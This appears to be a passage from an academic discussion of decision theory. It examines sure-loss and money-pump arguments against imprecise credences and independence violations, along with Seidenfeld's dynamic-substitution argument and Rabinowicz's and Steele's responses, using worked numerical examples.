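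In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) lists Steele and Seamus Bradley among several authors who had argued in this way that an agent who maximises her lowest expected utility must take both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue against Elga that an agent without precise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Steele evidently did not think that cases like Elga's were enough to show that such agents are irrational.

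### Losses the agent may avoid

The agent in the Allais tree has to pay the fee if she chooses by her preferences. Elga's agent may lose $5, but she may also accept the bets. Gustafsson calls schemes that leave the agent this freedom "non-forcing", and points out that they are a poor way to exploit her, because she may choose the option that costs the exploiter something.

The difference matters for the sure-loss argument because a theory that merely permits a sure loss is perhaps incomplete, and we could add a rule that tells the agent to avoid the loss without requiring her to rank every pair of options. Sud proposes such a rule, which he calls Forward Looking. Under this rule, the agent considers which sequences of choices are best under at least one permissible probability. Accepting both bets is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, accepting only the first is best below that range, and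 accepting only the second is best above it. Refusing both is never best. If the agent accepts the first bet, either choice at the second square completes an acceptable sequence. If she refuses the first, she might refuse the second too, so she should accept the first.

At the second square the agent ignores what she did before, so Sud's rule respects subtree consistency. Oddly, the rule makes the bet she must accept depend on the order of the offers, though this doesn't trouble Sud. He proves that the rule prevents such losses in any finite series of choices between two bets on a single proposition.

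The rule does not extend easily to choices among three options. Sud describes a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors and then one of three more. The prizes depend on whether a proposition q is true. The contestant has no settled opinion about q, so every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. Door 4 pays $4 if q is true and costs $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 pays $2 either way. The totals below are given first for q true, then for q false.

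| First choice | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 / $1 | $5 / $9 | $11 / $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 / $6 | $1 / $14 | $7 / $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 / $3 | $4 / $11 | $10 / $9 |

Each of the last three doors is best under some probability, so the contestant may pick any of them when the time comes. But whether or not q is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. So whichever door he picks first, he may then complete a sequence that guarantees a loss. Sud concludes that this harder case repairs Elga's argument, but the case still doesn't force the contestant to lose, since he may pick door 6.

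Gustafsson tries to turn the permission into a requirement. The agent with permissible probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 for a candidate's victory can illustrate his tree. She finds a bet on the candidate and a bet against the candidate incomparable, and small fees do not change this. She faces up to four squares:

1. Take the bet on the candidate for a fee of 0.1, or continue.
2. Take the same bet for a fee of 0.2, or continue.
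3. Take the bet against the candidate for free, or continue.
4. Take the bet on the candidate for free, or the bet against for a fee of 0.1.

At the fourth square she may take either bet. At the third, she can take the bet against for free. If she continues, she might end up paying for that bet, and she cannot get anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore take the free bet. At the second square she may pay 0.2 for the bet on the candidate or continue to the free bet against, since she finds these incomparable. So if she continues at the first square, she might pay 0.2 for a bet that costs 0.1 there, and again she cannot get anything she prefers. She therefore pays 0.1 at the start, although the last square offers the same bet for free.

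The argument depends on a principle of precaution, which forbids an agent to continue if she might end up with something worse than what she passes up and cannot end up with anything she prefers to it. Gustafsson defends this by supposing that she continues and ends up with the worse option. Her sequence of choices is irrational, he says, so one of the choices must be. It can't be the last one, since she did not prefer the alternative and what she passed up earlier is no longer relevant. It must therefore be the decision to continue. Whether that decision is rational can't depend on what she does later, so it is irrational even if she goes on to choose well.

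The precaution seems excessive for an agent who knows how she will break ties. If she is certain that she would take the free bet at the fourth square, she loses nothing by continuing. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about how confident she is, and that her tie-breaking habit cannot make the other option irrational when she gets there. But he assumes from the outset that a sequence ending in an avoidable loss is irrational. Levi rejected that assumption in cases like Elga's, so this defence gives him no reason to change his mind. The sure-loss argument is therefore weaker against incomplete preferences than against violations of independence.

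### Whether the better plan was available

Seidenfeld's reply about independence is that the agent had no better option. In the Allais tree, she would have gambled at the later square, so the free plan was never available to her. According to Thoma, Steele finds this reply unsatisfying. Gustafsson answers a similar objection about cyclic preferences by saying that the agent's first choice may well be rational given her preferences, but that he is criticising the preferences themselves. Those preferences are why she can't rely on herself to carry out the better plan.

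Briggs makes a related point about Rhoda, who would get the bonus and the million if she accepted the information and then took the million. She is able to do each of these things when the time comes, so a plan can be available to her even if she can never choose the whole of it at once. Briggs thinks Rhoda's choices are irrational because they leave her with something she herself considers worse and frustrate the aim of getting the best consequences.

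Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better in every state, but she denies that this is Rhoda's situation. She argues that sophisticated choice makes most sense if we think of an agent as a series of selves, each of which can influence the later ones but cannot choose for them. She compares Rhoda to two people with the same preferences, one of whom decides whether to accept the information while the other makes the later choice. Each does the best she can given what the other will do. The result is worse for both than another pair of choices, but on the standard view in game theory neither person is irrational. If instead a single agent persists through the tree and can choose whole plans, resolute choice becomes the natural policy, and Rhoda accepts the bonus and takes the million.

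Buchak and Briggs agree that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks such losses are irrational must reject Rhoda's preferences. Buchak thinks these two views fit together badly. Steele appears to hold both, since Thoma lists her among those who doubt that choosing against one's preferences can be rational.

Ulysses shows why a sure loss is not always a sign of irrationality. He accepts some humiliation at the mast that another plan would have spared him, but this seems prudent because he expects his tastes to change. Thoma sets cases of temptation like this apart, because avoiding the loss would require the agent to choose an outcome she likes less at the time. Rhoda's tastes don't change, and she always wants more money, so her loss is harder to excuse and we can more easily see how she might have avoided it.

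### Avoiding the loss without changing preferences

Thoma accepts that something is wrong with an agent who pays the fee, but denies that the remedy is to satisfy independence. She thinks that if an agent's attitudes to lotteries count among her ends, we cannot defend even the principle that a rational agent prefers one option to another when its outcome is better in every state. Someone who badly wants to know in advance what she will get might prefer a certain outcome to a lottery that would give her something better in every state, and if certainty is one of her ends, this preference serves it well.

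The sure-loss argument must therefore assume that only outcomes matter in themselves. But Thoma argues that, on this assumption, an agent has considerable freedom in how she ranks lotteries. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that might win him 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If so, an agent can occasionally choose against her own ranking of lotteries without being irrational, as long as she doesn't take or avoid risks to an extreme degree.

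The agent in the Allais tree can then avoid the loss in two ways, both of which start with refusing to pay the fee. She can take the million at the later square, as a resolute chooser would, or she can gamble, which leaves her with lottery A. Neither plan leaves her worse off on every ticket than another plan would have, and she keeps her Allais preferences under both.

Steele's likely answer follows from the view she and Stefánsson defend, that a preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about. On this view, an agent who prefers the gamble at the later square has no remaining reason to take the million. A defender of Steele could add that the criticism doesn't depend on any general principle about lotteries, because the agent herself prefers the sure million to $995,000 and her own way of choosing leaves her with $995,000. Thoma would reply that if the agent's preferences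 among the lotteries still open to her define her ends, she served those ends at every square she reached. The sure-loss argument therefore works only if we can hold an agent to her preferences at each square and still criticise her for where the resulting choices lead.

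## Indifferent branches, and whether dropping ordering is safer than dropping independence

Seidenfeld accepts the sophisticated chooser's defence that the better plan was never open to her, so he needs a different objection to preferences that violate independence. Steele explains in the abstract of *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* that she takes up his objection for people who deny that sure losses matter. If those people are right, the sure-loss argument gives us no reason to choose between Levi's theory and cumulative prospect theory. Seidenfeld claims to give a reason in his 1988 article. According to the *Editors' Note*, he argues that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequential decisions that Levi's way of giving up ordering avoids.

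### Swapping one branch for another just as good

The argument depends on dynamic substitution, which is roughly the principle that an acceptable plan stays acceptable if we replace one of its later moves with another that the agent finds exactly as good at that point. Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995) states this principle in his Swedish article *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*.

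A simple example (not Seidenfeld's own) shows how an agent who squares cumulative probabilities violates it. If a fair coin lands tails, she gets a prize worth 1. If it lands heads, she chooses between a sure 1 and a 50% chance of a prize worth 4. When she makes that choice, the gamble is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1 to her, so she is indifferent between the two options.

Before the toss, the plan to take the sure 1 and the plan to gamble do not tie. If she plans to take the sure 1, she gets 1 however the coin lands, so the plan is worth 1. If she plans to gamble, she has a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of nothing. The weight of the top prize is 0.25² = 0.0625 and the weight of the middle prize is 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5, so the plan is worth 4 × 0.0625 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.75. The plan to gamble is worth less because squaring puts a high value on certainty, and under that plan she is no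 longer certain to get 1.

Now suppose she can instead take a sure 0.9 before the toss. She would turn it down if heads led only to the sure 1, but accept it if heads led only to the gamble. Swapping two options she calls equally good has changed what she should do at the start, which dynamic substitution rules out. If heads leads to a choice between them, whether she should take the 0.9 depends on how she will break the tie, and her preferences at the later square don't determine that.

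A tiny bonus can break the indifference in a way that leaves her worse off. If the gamble's prize rises from 4 to 4.01, the gamble is worth 1.0025 at the square, so she will take it. Working backwards, a sophisticated chooser then values the tree at about 0.7506. If she had expected to take the sure 1, the larger prize has lowered the tree's value by almost a quarter, and before the toss she would pay to prevent the increase.

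Rabinowicz illustrates the same problem with Allais's prizes and no tied choice. His agent has an 11% chance of reaching a second square and otherwise wins nothing. If she goes up at the start, she can choose at the second square between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she goes down, she pays a small fee and can choose there between that gamble and nothing. She knows that she would take the million over the gamble. But at the start she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so she goes down. Rabinowicz then replaces the gamble on the lower branch with the sum she finds exactly as good, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000. Going down now gives her only an 11% chance of less than a million, so she goes up instead.

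In the original version of this tree, she is also certain to regret at some stage that she went down. She will either miss the second square, having paid the fee for nothing, or reach it and face two options that are both worse than the two she would have had by going up. Rabinowicz finds this embarrassing but perhaps tolerable, because the regret need not last. She may go on to win $5 million, whereas if she had gone up she would have settled for $1 million.

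### Ties that make no difference

An expected utility maximiser is indifferent in the coin example when the prize is worth 2, since a 50% chance of it is worth 1. Both plans are then worth 1 from the start, so she turns down the 0.9 without needing to know how she will break the tie. Raising the prize by 0.01 raises the value of the tree by 0.0025. The same reasoning applies to any tied branches, because in her calculation a branch contributes only its expected utility multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Swapping it for another with the same expected utility therefore leaves the total unchanged.

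The same calculation explains why Seidenfeld could exempt Levi. An agent with several permissible assignments of probability and utility is indifferent between two options only if they have equal expected utility under every assignment. In the election example, the bet on the candidate is worth 4 at the lower permissible probability and 7 at the higher. A bet that pays 20 if the candidate wins and a fair coin lands heads has the same two values. Swapping one bet for the other inside a plan doesn't change the plan's expected utility under either assignment, so it cannot change whether the plan is E-admissible. The agent violates ordering because of the options she can't compare, and dynamic substitution doesn't apply to those.

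### Whether the principle begs the question

McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, objected that people who reject independence have no reason to accept the principle. Rabinowicz explains the objection using a similar principle for chance points, under which a plan stays acceptable if we replace one of its possible results with an equally good one. Anyone with the Allais preferences already rejects this similar principle. She finds a certain sum of money exactly as good as the gamble, but prefers an 11% chance of the gamble to an 11% chance of that sum. If swaps at chance points can make a plan worse, she can ask why swaps at her own choice points can't.

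In the same issue, Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988) attacked violations of independence directly. According to Gustafsson, Hammond used a tree with a further choice at the start and assumed that a strict preference survives if we make the preferred option slightly worse.

In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to prove the principle from conditions that a sophisticated chooser already accepts. One is ordering: her choices among plans always reflect a single ranking of them. The other, dynamic feasibility, is his name for backward induction, in which she counts a plan as open to her only if she would carry it out. He also assumed that her values stay the same throughout. Rabinowicz quotes the proof, which runs as follows:

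1. Take two plans that differ only at one later square, where they pick different but equally good options. Offer the agent both plans alongside a third that is clearly worse.
2. Both options are acceptable at the later square, so by dynamic feasibility both plans are acceptable at the start. By ordering, she must be indifferent between them.
3. Indifference is transitive, so the result still holds after further swaps at other squares.
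4. By ordering, plans she finds equally good are acceptable in the same circumstances, which gives dynamic substitution.

Rabinowicz disputes the second step. In the coin example, both options are acceptable after heads, but the plan to take the sure 1 is worth more than the plan to gamble. Whether both plans are acceptable at the start depends on what the agent expects to do when options tie. Rabinowicz considers three answers, which the table applies to the coin example.

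| What she assumes about the tied choice | Plan to take the sure 1 | Plan to gamble | If offered 0.9 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will keep to whichever plan she starts | 1 | 0.75 | Declines |
| She is equally likely to pick either option, so she can't count on either plan | Not feasible | Not feasible | Accepts |
| She is equally likely to pick either, but a plan is feasible if she might carry it out | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | Accepts |

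If she will keep to her plan, both plans are feasible but only the plan to take the sure 1 is acceptable. If she treats her later choice as random and can't count on either plan, neither is acceptable. She can only continue and see what she picks. That gamble gives her a 1/8 chance of 4, a 3/4 chance of 1 and a 1/8 chance of nothing, and it is worth 0.8125. Either way, the second step of the proof fails.

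That step works under the weaker notion of feasibility, because both plans now lead to the same random pick and so are equally good. But a plan's value then depends on what else is available at the later square. Suppose the alternative at the start is worth 0.8. The plan to gamble is better than that alternative when the sure 1 is also available after heads, but worse when it isn't, because the plan is then worth only 0.75. The agent no longer has a single ranking of plans, so the ordering condition that the rest of Seidenfeld's proof needs fails.

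### Whether the tie survives

Seidenfeld replied twice in 2000, after Rabinowicz had published a further version of the criticism in 1997. In one reply, *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000), he considers preferences exactly like those in the coin example, where two lotteries tie but their even mixtures with a third do not. He argues that when such an agent reasons backwards, her indifference between the two lotteries cannot stay stable at every choice point. His proof assumed stable values, so he concludes that Rabinowicz overlooked one of its conditions.

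He may mean that if the agent always takes the sure 1 after heads because it was part of her plan, she behaves like someone who prefers it. Rabinowicz (2000) replied in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* by clarifying what stability requires. The coin example suggests one answer, though not necessarily his. Throughout the tree, she is indifferent between a sure 1 and the gamble, and she prefers the mixture containing the sure 1 to the mixture containing the gamble. Once the coin lands heads, she no longer faces the mixtures. If a small bonus on the gamble would make her take it at that point, she did not prefer the sure 1, even if she would have chosen it without the bonus.

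Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, then tried to derive an inconsistency another way. A called-off act takes effect only if some event occurs, like the choice after heads. He links the agent's present preferences between two acts to her preferences on the supposition that the event occurs, and links those to the preferences she will have once it has occurred. He argues that if independence fails, there are two called-off acts that are both admissible in one sequential decision even though she strictly prefers one to the other. In the coin example, these would be the plan worth 1 and the plan worth 0.75.

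This is inconsistent only if a series of acceptable moves always makes an acceptable plan, and an agent who breaks ties by keeping to her plan can deny that. Seidenfeld also has a reason not to insist on that principle. In Elga's case, Levi's agent may find it E-admissible to refuse each bet as it comes, although she strictly prefers accepting both to refusing both. If the agent who drops independence is incoherent on these grounds in the coin example, so is Levi's agent in Elga's case, unless Levi's further rules stop her from refusing both bets.

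### Steele's diagnosis

Steele thinks the critics have misidentified what is persuasive in Seidenfeld's argument. In her abstract, she locates "the critical issue" in how we model future choices between indifferent branches. On one reconstruction of this point, Seidenfeld doesn't need to assume or prove dynamic substitution. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, so she has to put something in place of the choice node where her options tie. An expected utility maximiser gets the same result whichever option she puts there. The agent who squares probabilities gets 1, 0.75 or 0.8125 depending on what she puts there, and her theory of preference doesn't settle which to use.

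This avoids McClennen's objection because she doesn't have to agree that the two plans are equally good. She only has to explain how she decides whether to take the 0.9. The principle of precaution from *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't settle that choice either. Continuing might turn out better or worse than the 0.9, so both choices remain permissible.

Steele also considers how someone might resist Seidenfeld's conclusion. The responses tested here are reconstructed from works on both sides of the dispute.

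The simplest is a rule for ties. When the agent's present preferences don't decide, she follows the plan that looked best at the start. She then expects to take the sure 1, values the tree at 1 and declines the 0.9. Rabinowicz notes that the economist Geir Asheim developed a similar rule. It is much less demanding than resolute choice, because she never acts against her present preferences. The rule conflicts with subtree consistency if it makes the gamble unacceptable in the larger tree, since the gamble would be acceptable in a fresh choice. She could reply that the rule is only a habit she can rely on, and that breaking it would not be irrational.

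The rule works only for exact ties. With a prize of 4.01 she prefers the gamble after heads, so there is no tie for her original plan to break. In his 2020 paper on independence, Gustafsson uses a similar small change to turn violations that involve a tie into violations that involve only strict preferences. He worsens the option that does better in the mixture instead of improving the other, and he relies on transitivity and a dominance principle. Anyone who adopts the tie rule therefore still has to defend what the sophisticated chooser does when the options no longer tie.

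She could accept the drop from 1 to about 0.75. Ulysses faces a similar jump if a slightly sweeter song is enough to make him stay on the island. When an agent's later preferences conflict with her present plan, a tiny change can alter what she will do and so make a large difference to her now. This seems a fair defence if we already accept sophisticated choice for someone whose tastes never change. It won't satisfy those who think such a person shouldn't have to treat her later self as an obstacle.

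Rabinowicz prefers a different remedy, which he calls wise choice in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). The agent uses foresight but can also, to some degree, adjust her later preferences to fit the plan she has adopted. If she can come to prefer the sure 1 after heads, the bonus does no harm. Wise choice gives up the requirement that her preferences at a square not depend on how she got there, so it is open to Steele and Stefánsson's doubts about resolute choice.

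### Incomparable branches in Levi's theory

Levi's agent also has to predict choices that her preferences don't settle, even though she doesn't judge the options equally good. Suppose she can take a flat 4.5 or go on to choose between a bet on the candidate and a bet against. The bet on is worth 4 under one permissible probability and 7 under the other, and the bet against is worth 6 and 3 respectively. If she is sure which bet she will pick, she may take the 4.5, because it is incomparable with either bet. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick either, going on is worth 5 under both probabilities, so she must decline the 4.5.

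Her position still has an advantage that doesn't depend on ties. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove that an agent must rank all options in a complete and transitive order if the best plans for any larger tree are to prescribe the same choices in a subtree as the agent would make facing that subtree alone. Levi's theory can't guarantee this match. But Huntley and Troffaes also show that backward induction can work without such an order, and that where it does, every optimal plan prescribes choices that will still be optimal later.

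E-admissibility has this weaker property. If a plan is best under some permissible assignment, it must contain the best choice under that assignment at every square it has a positive probability of reaching, so the agent will find that choice E-admissible when she arrives. The agent who squares probabilities lacks this assurance, because with the bonus in place, her best plan at the start requires her to take the sure 1, which she will reject when the time comes. This supports Seidenfeld's view that giving up ordering is safer than giving up independence.

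The support weakens if Levi's agent then chooses among E-admissible options by their lowest expected utility. Suppose she gets the bet on the candidate if a fair coin, unconnected with the election, lands tails. If it lands heads, she chooses between that bet and a bet against the candidate with 1 added to both payoffs.

| | Expected utility at 0.4 | Expected utility at 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
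| Bet on, judged after heads | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Improved bet against, judged after heads | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan to take the bet on | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Plan to take the improved bet against | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

After heads, both bets are E-admissible and the security test ties. Applied before the toss, the test favours betting against the candidate, which balances the bet she gets on tails. If someone offers her a sure 5 before the toss, she should take it if she will later bet on the candidate and decline it if she will bet against. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs of the bet on the candidate after heads leads her to take that bet. The lowest expected utility of the tree then drops from 5.5 to 4.05, so an improvement has again made her situation much worse by her own standard.

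Seidenfeld could answer that the two bets are not indifferent, since neither permissible probability makes them equal, so dynamic substitution doesn't apply. That is true, but if the difficulty is predicting a choice that the agent's preferences leave open, describing the relation between the bets differently doesn't remove it. The security test causes this difficulty, which fits Steele's earlier point about two-step rules. Levi could drop the test, but he would then need another rule, such as Sud's, to stop the agent from refusing both of Elga's bets.
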